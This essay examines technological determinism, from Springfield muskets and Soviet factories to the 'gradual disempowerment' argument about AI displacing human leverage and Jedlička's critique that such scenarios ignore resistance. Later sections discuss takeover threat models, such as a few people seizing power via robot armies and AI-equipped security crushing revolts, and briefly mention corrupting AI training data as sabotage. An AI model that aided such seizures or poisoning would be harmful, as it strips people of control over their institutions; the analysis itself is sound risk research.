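An adaptationist can answer that interchangeable manufacture could not yet outcompete craft production. David Hounshell concluded in *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984) that the Springfield armoury's interchangeable guns almost certainly cost more than guns made by traditional methods. France needed large numbers of muskets quickly, and craftsmen could supply them, whereas American officers had time and public money to spend on a musket that soldiers could repair by swapping parts. This answer is plausible, and it isn't circular, because Hounshell could study the costs without assuming that the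 method was bound to succeed. But it also means that the technology developed where competition was weak, because a patron was willing to pay for it, as the US air force later paid for numerical control.

Britain adopted the American method of making guns by machine when its need for rifles grew. In 1854, as Britain entered the Crimean War and its army struggled to get enough rifles from private gunmakers, a government committee toured the American armouries and bought machines for the factory at Enfield. The Americans had by then spent forty years making the method work, so the British could buy it nearly complete. Historians broadly agree about these events, but not about how much American success owed to high wages and how much to the army's money.

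### Soviet and East German factories

Soviet planners bought much of their first generation of modern factories from capitalists. Albert Kahn, whose firm had designed Ford's plants in Detroit, designed the tractor factory at Stalingrad, and Ford gave technical help to a car plant at Nizhny Novgorod. The factories came with assembly lines and foremen, and most workers were on piece rates. But they did not bring private owners or bankruptcy or, for most of the Soviet period, mass unemployment. This fits Heilbroner's remark about the industrial manager.

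The Soviet economy can also serve as a test of competition, because rivalry with the West affected some of its industries and not others. An army that fell behind risked defeat, so the military posted its own inspectors in arms factories, where they could reject faulty goods. For decades, Soviet tanks and missiles matched or nearly matched Western ones. The car industry had no such inspectors, and the state let in almost no foreign cars. The most familiar Soviet car, based on a 1960s Fiat, went on sale in 1970 and stayed in production with modest changes into the twenty-first century. Arms factories also got the best engineers and materials, which complicates the comparison, but the government gave them priority because of the rivalry.

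The East German Trabant failed soon after it lost its protection from Western competition. The factory at Zwickau had made much the same small car since 1964, and buyers waited ten years or more for one. In July 1990 East Germany adopted the West German mark, and Western cars became easy to buy. Demand for the Trabant collapsed, and the last one left the line in April 1991. East German firms also suddenly had to pay wages in a strong currency, so a more modern car might have struggled too, though it might not have failed so quickly.

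### Do premodern societies count?

A determinist could object that a country of sword-wearing lords is no guide to the modern world. Matthijs Maas replies to this kind of objection in *No True Scotland*. He has collected cases of premodern societies that took surprising technological paths, such as Cahokia, a Native American city on the Mississippi that developed a complex, hierarchical society without writing. He says some people dismiss such cases because the societies were not "true" technological civilisations, and he argues that nobody has a defensible test for which ones are.

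Judging societies by their impressive ruins leaves out people who built in wood, such as the Kushans, whose tower at Peshawar reportedly stood at least 400 feet high before lightning burned it down. Survival is also a problematic test, because some states fell to rivals with simpler technology. The hardest test to dismiss is whether a society helped bring about the Industrial Revolution, but historians still disagree about whether the Revolution depended on coal, printing, population or a culture of improvement, so they can't say which earlier technologies mattered. Maas adds that slow change makes premodern societies better for some purposes, because one invention had time to take effect before the next arrived.

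He includes Heilbroner among those who draw the line at industrial capitalism, because Heilbroner thought that technical change before capitalism looked more contingent without an "economic force field" to guide it. But Heilbroner's line is a condition that a historian can check in any century by asking whether people were under pressure to get the most for the least. If they were not, a conditional determinist expects their technologies to vary, so Cahokia is evidence against a single fixed path for all societies but not against conditional determinism. Premodern states that fought one another for centuries but kept using very different weapons and ways of raising armies would be a bigger problem for that view. Tokugawa Japan belongs in the comparison whether the line is industrial capitalism or competitive pressure.

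Maas wants to use generous criteria for including societies and to give convergent and divergent cases equal weight. That is a sensible way to choose cases, but it can't show how common divergence was. Collecting surprising cases will produce many examples of divergence even if it was rare, and nobody has a matching list of neighbouring peoples who independently followed the usual path.

### Who loses by holding back?

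The cases in this section share a selection bias. Historians wrote about Japanese guns and London's power stations because something striking happened there. They are less likely to write about a country that came under pressure and changed nothing, or one where a technology lapsed in peacetime and never returned. Perrin chose Japan partly because he wanted an example of disarmament, and Dafoe chose it because it looked like a clear test. A fairer test would list times when competition rose or fell sharply, without regard to what happened next, and count how often technology changed accordingly.

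London's suppliers stayed small even though Britain in 1905 was in an intense industrial rivalry with Germany and the United States, so the outcome alone is a poor guide to how strong competition was. It is better to ask who could take something from the people who held back. A daimyo with old guns lost nothing to other daimyo while the shogun kept the peace. Neither a London borough nor a Soviet car plant could lose its customers. French ministers in 1800 could lose a war, but muskets that took longer to make would not have helped them win it.

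On this reading, restraint lasted while rivals were absent or had to obey the same rule, and it ended when someone not bound by the rule arrived or the ruler stopped enforcing it. The evidence for this is better than the evidence that technology needs competition to spread. The American armouries developed an expensive method without much competition, and the people of Kumamoto acquired more guns in peacetime because boar were eating their crops.

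This bears on Perrin's hope for nuclear weapons. The shogun could search travellers, hold hostages and punish any lord who broke the peace, but nobody has that power over nuclear states. An agreement among all of them would have one advantage over the shogun's system, though, because it would leave no foreign power outside it to arrive with better weapons.

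## Is the gradual disempowerment argument a conditional determinism?

A Japanese lord with old guns and a London borough with a small power station could hold out because nobody could take anything from them. The gradual disempowerment argument reverses this reasoning. It holds that governments and companies treat ordinary people well largely because people can withhold work, taxes and cooperation, and that people lose this leverage if AI does the work instead.

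Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, released in January 2025. That July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues presented a shorter version, *Position*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They think people could lose influence without any sudden jump in AI's abilities and without AI systems conspiring, whereas many scenarios of AI catastrophe involve machines that suddenly deceive or overpower people. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours in an interview recorded in August 2025 that this could happen even if every AI faithfully served whoever operated it.

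### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims. The first is that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems serving their interests explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without their labour and thought. As the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. The systems also affect one another, as when a rich company buys influence over the law and the law then makes it richer. If several systems drift at once, people would probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and might be unable to keep themselves alive.

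A government's budget can show the difference between explicit and implicit alignment. Suppose a government raises 100 a year, 60 from taxes on wages and 40 from companies. Workers threaten a year-long strike unless it meets a demand that would cost 20. The strike would cost the government 60, so it saves money by giving in. Later, AI does most of the work, and the government gets 95 from the companies that run it and 5 from wages. The same strike now costs it 5, and giving in still costs 20. Implicit alignment has almost gone, but explicit alignment remains because the strikers can still vote the government out. Much of the argument therefore depends on what happens to their vote.

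### Why anyone would go along with it

In the earlier example of a machine that costs 100 a year and does the work of two people, employers buy it when the wage is above 50. If its cost falls to 20 and firms can buy as many as they like, they will employ people only at a wage of 10 or less. Nobody can live on that if food and rent cost 30. Economists point out that some useful work will always remain for people at some wage. Duvenaud accepts this, but thinks the trouble of employing people may outweigh the value of their work. He says firms do not want to hire twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and he expects adults to seem just as unreliable compared with machines.

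Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers everywhere to come under pressure to use fewer people. Their most determinist claim is that anyone who holds out "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". This is what Dafoe would call selection, and it is believable about a firm that keeps its clerks while its rivals replace theirs. But they apply the claim to social life as well as to business and government, and it is hard to see who would displace a person who prefers human friends.

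Some of the pressure comes from expectations. Duvenaud thinks investors will stop paying for universities and other training once they believe that machines will earn a better return. Fewer people would then learn the skills that might have kept them in work, so the investors' forecast would be partly self-fulfilling.

Each decision can also look responsible. Suppose machine surgeons lose one patient in a thousand and human surgeons lose three. A hospital that insists on human surgeons lets two more patients in every thousand die. Duvenaud compares using human surgeons in that case to letting a child operate on Take Your Kid to Work Day. Patients who choose the machine are right to do so, but they are not choosing a country in which doctors have no bargaining power.

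Governments have similar reasons to adopt AI, and some uses would replace people whom rulers now depend on. Anyone who attempts a coup today has to persuade officers and soldiers to go along with it. Duvenaud says a few people with administrator access to an army of robots could take over without convincing anyone.

He also expects trouble from citizens who live on public payments and have nothing to do but campaign for larger ones. He thinks a state that allowed as much protest as it does now might collapse, so governments would restrict protest, and those that did would have an advantage over the rest. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, pointed out a tension in supposing that the same citizens are losing their power and frightening the government. Wiblin also doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to leave a prime minister no choice. Both doubts seem reasonable, at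 least for the early stages. A government that fears its voters still has a reason to please them, which may be cheaper than repressing them if AI has made the country rich.

### Culture without conquerors

Kulveit and colleagues rely less on rivalry to explain why culture would change. They emphasise the appeal of what AI offers, as well as network effects, in which a product becomes more useful to each person as others take it up. Someone whose friends all spend their evenings on a service run by AI misses their conversation if she stays away. But nobody takes her job or her land, and her friends could all leave if they agreed to.

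Duvenaud's example is OpenAI's attempt in 2025 to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5. So many users had formed intense relationships with GPT-4o that the company could not ignore their protests. Duvenaud concedes that this was not disempowerment, since people wanted GPT-4o and got it. These users resemble the racing cyclists who decided what counted as a good tyre. By Dafoe's ranking, this kind of competition leaves people plenty of choice, because their tastes decide what wins.

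Taste would offer less protection if AI shaped it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson praises a related point from Kulveit and colleagues, that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. He agrees that this limit would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete. Duvenaud illustrates the limit with the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected violence and sex. A crusade and the Inquisition destroyed them, so they are better evidence that non-violence endangers a culture than that celibacy does.

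Davidson also objected that people would still decide which films and books sell, as long as they had money to spend. Duvenaud replied that such films and books would survive only as a small niche beside a far larger machine economy, whose members could one day overrun it. If he is right, culture is safe as long as people keep their wealth and someone protects their property. The cultural part of the argument therefore depends heavily on the economic and political parts.

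### The argument as a conditional

Kulveit and colleagues do not use the term "conditional determinism", but their argument can be written as one. It has four conditions:

- AI can do most of what people now do for firms, states and audiences, and do it better or more cheaply.
- Firms and states go on competing, so those that keep people in these roles lose ground.
- Nobody changes the rules in a way that removes this disadvantage.
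- Institutions serve people mainly because they need them.

If all four conditions hold, people gradually lose influence over the institutions they live under. This conditional can be true even if one of them is never met, just as it can be true that a dam will fail if the river rises ten metres, even if the river never rises more than five.

Kulveit's short version of the argument is also a conditional. In his February 2025 essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, he writes that civilisation serves people mostly because they are useful to it, so we should expect it to serve them less well when human thinking stops being useful. He leaves out competition and rules because they explain only how people stop being useful. Civilisation's dependence on people would matter even if there were only one company and one state.

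Kulveit and colleagues largely assume the condition about AI's abilities. They explain why AI differs from earlier machines, which replaced people in some tasks but still needed them for others, and then ask what happens as AI improves. They mostly assume the path claim and argue for the effects claim. A critic could question the path claim without denying that AI will become very capable. Noble's machine tools could have kept control with skilled machinists or moved it to an office, and AI developers may have a similar choice between systems that help workers and systems that replace them. Workshop Labs, a project Wiblin mentions in his summary of the interview, is trying to let people create and own digital copies of their expertise. If it succeeded on a large scale, people might stay useful for longer, although a firm that could make many copies of one expert would need fewer of the others.

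Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will push firms and states to adopt AI, but they support this with plausible reasoning and little measurement. Competition is also too broad a condition. Duvenaud described a 2025 conference he helped organise, where a student who had worked with Dafoe spoke about how rivalry limits what states can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant replied with a game-theory model in which two rival powers can both keep spending heavily on welfare because neither has a reason to stop. If the model is right, a world with two AI powers might treat people better than one with ten, even if the two were bitter enemies.

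The condition about rules is the easiest for people to change deliberately. Kulveit and colleagues defend it by arguing that the systems reinforce one another. Their case for the condition about dependence is the most original part of the argument and relies mostly on history.

### Does being needed protect people?

Their clearest example is the rentier state, whose government gets its income from oil or another natural resource instead of taxing its people's work. Such governments often give citizens little say. Duvenaud describes members of a privileged class in Saudi Arabia who hold comfortable jobs with few duties and can expect to lose them if they make trouble for the crown prince.

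Duvenaud also mentions Norway, which shares its oil wealth through a strong democratic government. Norway had been a democracy for decades before it struck oil in 1969, which suggests that explicit control can survive when a state becomes rich without its citizens' work, provided they already have that control. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so the state has always needed them, and Norway is an imperfect test. Kulveit and colleagues admit that it is hard to see how much implicit alignment matters, since nobody has ever lived without it.

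Another difficulty is that being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what others need from them and survive the consequences. The Gulf states depend heavily on foreign workers, who have almost no political rights. An employer who can send a worker home and hire another can ignore him, however much the economy needs workers in general. Slaves also had little power, even though their owners depended on them for nearly everything.

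Duvenaud makes a weak claim and a strong claim about dependence. The weak claim is that rulers who need people must keep enough of them alive and fit for work. He tells 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and points out that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. The claim has exceptions, and he names Cambodia as perhaps the worst. Roughly a fifth of Cambodia's population died in less than four years under the Khmer Rouge, although the regime depended on the population to grow its rice.

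The strong claim is that rulers who need people also give them freedom, education and a share of the wealth, and Duvenaud thinks this explains the last two or three hundred years in the West. He supports it with a story from Dafoe, in which Prussia began to educate its people in the eighteenth century, against the wishes of its elites, because armies of musketeers were beating older kinds of army and needed educated recruits. Duvenaud suggests that the same process could run in reverse. The story is better evidence that rulers educate the people they need than that they share power with them. Prussia made schooling compulsory in 1763 but weighted votes for its own parliament by how much tax each man paid until 1918, so its people were useful to the state for a century and a half before they had an equal vote.

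*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether institutions today serve people well enough for voters and customers to notice mistakes and correct them, as Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires. If that assumption is too generous, the later steps of the argument need re-examining, and so do the remedies, which rely on the same powers of correction. Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, says that people's control over states is already very weak. This makes states' dependence on people more important to the argument, because if votes never did much, something else must explain why life in many countries is good. But it also makes it harder to believe that people could vote their way out of disempowerment.

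There is also some doubt about who would lose influence. In the comments on the *Gradual Disempowerment* post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter expected company owners to keep the surplus, since shareholders today get the profits while knowing little about what their companies do. On this view, the four conditions lead to a few people holding most of the power, and the commenter asked how those people would then lose it. A co-author replied that he agreed with much of this, but thought the owners' position would start to weaken when people began to grant rights to AI systems.

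Duvenaud answers the same objection with the example of English landowners before the Industrial Revolution. They held the land and the political connections, but most of the new wealth went to other people. He admits that he has no decisive argument against people keeping at least a small share forever. The case that most people would lose influence is much stronger than the case that everyone would. The second conclusion also requires that owners cannot control what they own. The oil states don't support this condition, because their rulers have kept control of the oil.

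### Beside Heilbroner, Misa and Dafoe

Kulveit and colleagues describe nearly the situation in which Heilbroner expected machines to drive history, where technical change is unrestrained and public control of it is weak. The biggest difference is that they predict a change in who holds political power, while he limited his predictions to the organisation of work. The people AI might replace include the technicians and bureaucrats he expected in any computerised society.

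The two theories nevertheless fit together. Heilbroner held that each technology requires a particular labour force. If institutions respond to the people they need, as Kulveit and colleagues think, a technology that requires hardly any workers would leave people with little political influence. Heilbroner's critics could point to the Lancashire spinners, who kept a good deal of control even while working with machines meant to break it. But those mills still needed people to run the spinning mules, and a union would have no bargaining power at a mill that needed no workers.

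Kulveit and colleagues cite Dafoe as related work and share his view that competition can force people to adopt what they would rather refuse. Dafoe's conditions, which concern how intense the competition is and whether a new arrangement wins, explain which arrangements spread but not whom they serve. A government could adopt AI everywhere because its rivals had, and still spend the proceeds on its people. To rule this out, Kulveit and colleagues need the condition about dependence. That condition is not specific to technology, since oil money can free a government from relying on its taxpayers even if it adopts no new technology.

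The argument also resembles Misa's macro histories. A historian studying a single hospital or ministry would find a board comparing death rates or officials trying to shorten a queue, but nobody deciding that people should have less influence. However, scale doesn't make the outcome likely, because the outcome could change at every scale if the rivals agreed on common rules.

The predicted outcome is also vague, and somebody will lose influence over something in almost any version of the next fifty years. Wiblin's summary mentions a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much control people are losing. The index could make the prediction testable if its designers decided in advance what would count as a loss.

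### When the outcome protects its own condition

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not be able to notice what was happening and stop it. Companies that profit from replacing workers have reason to use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and the laws they obtain make them richer still. AI could also give states unprecedented influence over what people think, which would make it harder for people to organise.

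Once the companies and the officials who depend on them control the state, nobody else can change the rules. That the rules stay the same is at first an assumption of the argument, but the outcome then guarantees it. So the argument begins as a conditional determinism and ends close to a hard one. It does not become law-like in Bimber's sense, because other futures were possible earlier. Hughes's idea of momentum is similar, since people can shape a young system more easily than an old one. But Britain did eventually reorganise its old electricity supply, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss that is "effectively irreversible".

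"Gradual Disempowerment" describes plausible ways for trouble in one system to worsen another, but it does not estimate how strong these effects are, and its conclusion depends on their strength. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence over the economy and 100 over the state, and AI reduces their influence over the economy by 10. If every 10 points lost over the economy lead to a loss of 5 over the state, and every 10 lost over the state lead to a further loss of 5 over the economy, the losses alternate between the two and shrink each time, from 10 to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. In total, people lose about 13 points over the economy and 7 over the state. They keep most of their influence over both, even though each system has made the other worse.

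If a loss of 10 in people's influence over either system causes a loss of 12 in the other, the losses go 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 and keep growing until people have no influence left. If each loss instead causes a smaller one in the other system, the systems still reinforce one another, but the losses shrink and don't end in disempowerment. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI, and the effects could be weak at first and grow stronger as institutions came to need people less.

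Past politics is an uncertain guide. Rich industries often get the laws they want, but not always. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, then one of the most powerful companies in the world. A defender of the argument could reply that the American state needed its workers and voters at the time, so the case doesn't show how a state that didn't need them would act. That is fair, but it rules out nearly all the evidence on either side and leaves only the oil states, which are few and differ from one another.

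In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tried to supply the missing step with a simulation. In this account, governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow problems. They hand decisions to AI because human deliberation looks expensive, and the experts who could have taken the decisions back leave or move to emergency work. Once human institutions fall below a certain level of competence, rebuilding them takes more resources than anyone will commit. The simulated institutions reach that level in 15 to 20 years. They still reach it, but in 25 to 35 years, if people have formal ways to contest decisions and governments must give a minimum of attention to important problems.

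The simulation makes the feedback easier to examine, but it isn't evidence that real institutions behave this way, because Sahoo chose the equations rather than estimating them from any government's history. The point of no return is one of those choices, so the irreversibility is assumed. If voters in the model pushed back harder as they lost work, it might never reach that point. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that merely expecting such a threshold can mobilise people against it.

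The step from systems that reinforce one another to a loss that nobody can undo is therefore mostly asserted. A more convincing route to the same result, and the one Duvenaud thinks likeliest in practice, is that people's connection to the state weakens for a while, perhaps until machines do much of the army's work, and then a small group seizes power in a coup or something like it. The losses don't have to grow without limit for this to happen, because people only have to be too weak to resist when somebody tries. But this route is less determinist, because it ends with particular people deciding to take power, and others could prevent them by guarding access to the machines.

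### Remedies and deadlines

Kulveit and colleagues propose responses in part of the paper, which would make little sense if they thought the outcome was fixed. They want researchers to measure how much influence people have in each system, to detect any decline. They suggest taxing AI revenue progressively and redistributing the proceeds, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and limiting what AI systems may own. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that advocate for people's interests at machine speed.

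Most of these proposals work by changing a condition. A tax on AI could remove the advantage firms gain by replacing people, but a tax in one country may only delay the change if rival countries do not adopt it, as in the earlier example of two trading countries. Oversight rules keep people in a role but do not necessarily give them influence. An official who has to review 2,000 machine decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them.

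Kulveit and colleagues call their remedies stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. The proposals for taxes and oversight need a government that still answers to its people, so they have to be adopted before the companies gain control of it. Sahoo's remedies are more drastic but have the same difficulty. They include restrictions on companies' political speech and budgets, which only a supermajority can alter, for preventing slow disasters. A legislature under the companies' influence would pass neither.

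In the interview, Duvenaud said that coordination could save people from these races to the bottom, and he thought the only stable good outcomes would involve strong global coordination. That frightens him too, because a mistake made by a world authority could last forever. He described a race between improving coordination and declining human influence. People have a lot of influence now but are bad at coordinating, while AI may later make coordination much easier, when people have less influence over what it is used for. He did not claim to know whether coordination would improve before people lost their influence.

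Some readers have taken the argument to be more determinist than this. Wiblin begins his summary with the claim that AI able to do all human work "inevitably" leads to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that it "could" in both the January and conference versions, and their conclusion does not call the outcome inevitable.

Someone who thinks an outcome is conditional can still think it very likely. According to Wiblin's summary, Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 percent. If doom required all four conditions above, and these were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 93 percent for all four to have a 75 percent chance of holding. But Duvenaud's figure may include other disasters, and the conditions are not independent if the outcome helps keep one of them in place.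 Anyone who accepts this self-reinforcement can be confident in the conclusion while being much less confident in each condition, so it matters a good deal that nobody has shown how strong the reinforcement is.

David Krueger, another of the six, wrote *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) and founded and runs Evitable, a nonprofit that helps society confront the risks of AI. He thinks people have less than five years to change course, according to the podcast For Humanity. A deadline fits an argument that begins as a conditional determinism and ends as a hard one, because it implies that people can change the conditions now but not later.

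## Does the argument leave out resistance?

If people can still change the conditions for gradual disempowerment, it matters whether they would try. Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks forecasters have hardly considered whether they would. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, released in August 2026, he calls gradual scenarios of AI catastrophe "essentially technologically deterministic", because in them society moves towards disaster with almost no resistance.

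He examines two such scenarios, one from Kulveit and colleagues and one from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Her *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden AI takeover with a build-up of smaller harms. In her example, manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations gradually weaken society until together they cause an irreversible collapse.

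Jedlička uses "determinism" partly to mean a way of building scenarios. A forecaster extends the trend in AI's abilities, works out what each advance would do to jobs and governments, and assumes that people's attitudes stay much as they are. Someone can do this without believing that history follows laws, so Kulveit and colleagues can't answer the charge by pointing out that they wrote "could". Jedlička also sees some value in determinist thinking because it draws attention to physical limits, such as energy, that will constrain AI whatever people want.

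### Feedback in one direction

In both scenarios, problems in one part of society worsen problems in others. Jedlička accepts this, but objects that the scenarios contain only positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same. They leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction against it, as when a room gets cold and the thermostat turns on the heating.

An argument that leaves out negative feedback can be wrong about where a process ends as well as how long it takes. In the earlier example of influence over the economy and the state, each loss of influence over one caused a loss 1.2 times as large over the other, and people ended up with nothing. Suppose instead that they win back a quarter of every loss, through strikes, lawsuits or elections, before it spreads. An initial loss of 10 points over the economy shrinks to 7.5, which causes a loss of 9 over the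 state, which they reduce to 6.75. Each loss is now a tenth smaller than the one before. People lose about 39 of their 100 points over the economy and 36 over the state, which is serious but not total.

If people win back only a tenth of each loss, the losses keep growing until people have nothing left. In this example, they have to recover more than a sixth to prevent this. A critic therefore has to show that resistance would be strong enough, and Jedlička does not estimate its strength. But Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate it either, and leaving resistance out of a scenario amounts to assuming that people recover none of their losses.

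Jedlička overstates his case when he says the feedback in these scenarios is exclusively positive. David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that AI advisers could help people see what was happening and coordinate against it. He called this the biggest reason for hope, but said it was unclear whether it would outweigh the forces pushing the other way. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend ways to protect people's influence. That doesn't mean they expect anyone to follow their recommendations, and their scenario describes what happens if nobody does.

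### Acting on a forecast

People respond to what they think is happening, whether or not they are right. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and all withdraw their money. A forecast that AI will make people powerless can also turn out to be false because people believe it and act in time to prevent it.

Jedlička's idea of a "social singularity" develops this point. A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold, usually the arrival of AI that is as capable as people or that rapidly improves itself. A social singularity is a break in the course of society that happens because people expect that threshold, and it may come first or even prevent the technological one. The term covers only reactions powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so not every protest or regulatory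 delay counts. In an earlier talk in Prague, *Bomb, Roller Coaster, Tree, and Mistletoe?*, Jedlička (2025) similarly argued that models of accelerating progress underestimate the chance that it will slow, stop or reverse.

The idea of a social singularity is a useful correction to forecasts that treat people as passively waiting for AI. But a movement counts as a social singularity only if it succeeds in redirecting AI, however many people join it. The concept therefore can't be used to predict whether a particular movement will succeed.

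Expectation can also bring about what people fear. Writing in Technology and Society in May 2026, the historian G. Pascal Zachary recalls the letter that Leo Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. In it, Einstein told President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might soon be possible and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. The letter led to the Manhattan Project, although Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. This fits Jedlička's definition quite well, because a political reaction came before the technology and redirected it, but in this case towards the bomb. Jedlička allows for this, and says that people who anticipate a singularity may speed it up.

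He also draws on reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. According to the theory, people who feel they are losing a freedom they value become motivated to get it back. Jedlička expects some people to react this way to AI that looks after them, especially if it monitors them or tells them what to do, and others to grow attached to it. He cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort while separated from their mothers.

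Jedlička suggests that society may divide into "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy because of it. This is plausible, and it makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely. But the resisters would face opponents with money and votes, and he doesn't claim to know which side would be larger.

Reactance may also be weakest in the cases that worry Kulveit and colleagues most. Patients who choose a machine surgeon because it is safer would notice no loss of freedom. Doctors and other people who lost their jobs would notice, so resistance is more likely to begin at work than among customers.

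### What the machine-breakers achieved

Jedlička's main historical evidence is two waves of machine-breaking in England. The Luddites attacked textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots. He dates the riots to 1830–1834, although most of the destruction took place in the first winter. He uses both revolts to show that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, but concedes that their direct impact "was often short-lived".

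The two revolts show that people resist, which makes a forecast of universal passivity look unlikely, but they differed in whether resistance changed the outcome. The Luddites included Yorkshire croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth and attacked the shearing frames that were replacing them. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the troubled districts, and a court at York had 17 men hanged the following January. Within a generation the frames had taken over the croppers' trade.

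The Swing rioters were poorer and less organised, and the courts hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in their 1969 book on the riots that the threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and that the labourers were by far the most effective machine-breakers of the century. Jedlička cites the book but could have made more of the example.

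The economics of threshing help explain the difference. Labourers threshed corn by hand in winter, when there was little other work, and if a machine replaced them, they claimed poor relief, which local farmers paid for through a tax. Suppose a parish has four equal farmers. Each year, a farmer can save 30 in wages by using a machine that costs 20, but his dismissed workers then need 20 in relief, which the four farmers split equally. If only one farmer mechanises, he gains 5, because he saves 30 and pays 20 for the machine and 5 in extra tax. If all four do, each pays 20 in extra tax and ends up 10 worse off.

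In this example, a small threat of riot is enough to change the farmers' minds. If the risk of a broken machine or a burnt barn costs a farmer more than 5 a year on average, he will go back to threshing by hand, and if his neighbours do the same they will all be better off. If the machine had saved him 60 instead of 30, the same threat would not have changed his mind. The real margins varied from farm to farm, but farm labour was cheap in the south of England, so the machines' advantage was probably small.

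Kulveit and colleagues could use this to reply, based on Dafoe's theory, that resistance has a lasting effect only if it changes what competition rewards, although they do not seem to have done so. Threshing machines were no more profitable after rioters were hanged, whereas a cloth merchant who gave up shearing frames would have lost orders to one who kept them. The farmers were also partly sheltered from competition, since the Corn Laws kept out much foreign grain. Even so, steam-powered threshing machines spread widely from the 1840s, as more labourers left the land. The riots had delayed mechanised threshing by a decade or two, a large part of a labourer's working life.

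Revolts can also change who makes the rules. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that English constituencies close to Swing riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832. These events are the best historical support for Jedlička's view that a failed revolt can redirect politics, but the Act gave the vote to better-off householders, not farm labourers. The labourers frightened existing voters, who gained most from the result.

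A similar reply applies to Jedlička's argument about political systems. He thinks the European Union's labour protections may help it absorb job losses, and that the Chinese Communist Party can control how firms use AI, so he doubts the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Different rules do make different outcomes likely, at least for a while, but trade may shrink the differences, as in the earlier example of two countries where only one taxed a new method. China is also a weak example of avoiding disempowerment, because a party that controls AI tightly while giving citizens little say has not protected their influence.

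He also expects early decisions to send countries down separate paths that are hard to leave. In 1846, for example, the British Parliament settled a dispute over how far apart the rails of a railway should be, and later builders had to follow its choice. Separate paths count against a single fixed future, but a country that starts down a bad one may be unable to leave it, which is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

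### Strikes, trucks and robot soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to Jedlička. But their work already contains an answer to his main point, as he acknowledges. They assume that a security apparatus equipped with AI would prevent a revolution. Duvenaud made a related argument in the 80,000 Hours interview *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026), released seven months before Jedlička's critique.

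Duvenaud's example is the convoy of Canadian truckers who drove to Ottawa in 2022 to protest a vaccine requirement for crossing the border, and honked their horns there. He says that in future nobody will have big trucks, and that governments will find it much easier to take away other means of civil disobedience. The truckers are not a clear case of successful resistance, since police cleared them from the capital within about three weeks and the requirement lasted until the autumn. His example of the pandemic lockdowns is better. He thinks Canadian officials would have kept them longer if the economy hadn't needed people to go out to work.

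The defeat of the Luddites shows that a government can put down a revolt with ordinary soldiers, without robots. Automation would matter most when soldiers might change sides. In Petrograd in 1917, troops ordered to fire on crowds mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days. A government with automated weapons controlled by a few officials would not face that danger. This is the strongest of the replies to Jedlička, because it gives a reason past revolts might be a poor guide to future ones.

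Whether resistance works depends on timing, however. Jedlička lists resistance that has already begun, including hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Members of the Writers Guild of America stopped work for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. They succeeded while the studios still needed them, as the theory of implicit alignment would predict, and long before any government had a robot army. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are now often highly skilled, so they may be better placed to organise than farm labourers were.

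In the numerical example, people might recover a quarter of each loss at first, when they can still strike, and only a tenth later. If they act early, the losses may never grow large enough to weaken them. If they don't, they may cross the dividing line without noticing. The security argument is therefore no reason to expect people to fail early, and Jedlička's examples are little reason to expect them to succeed later.

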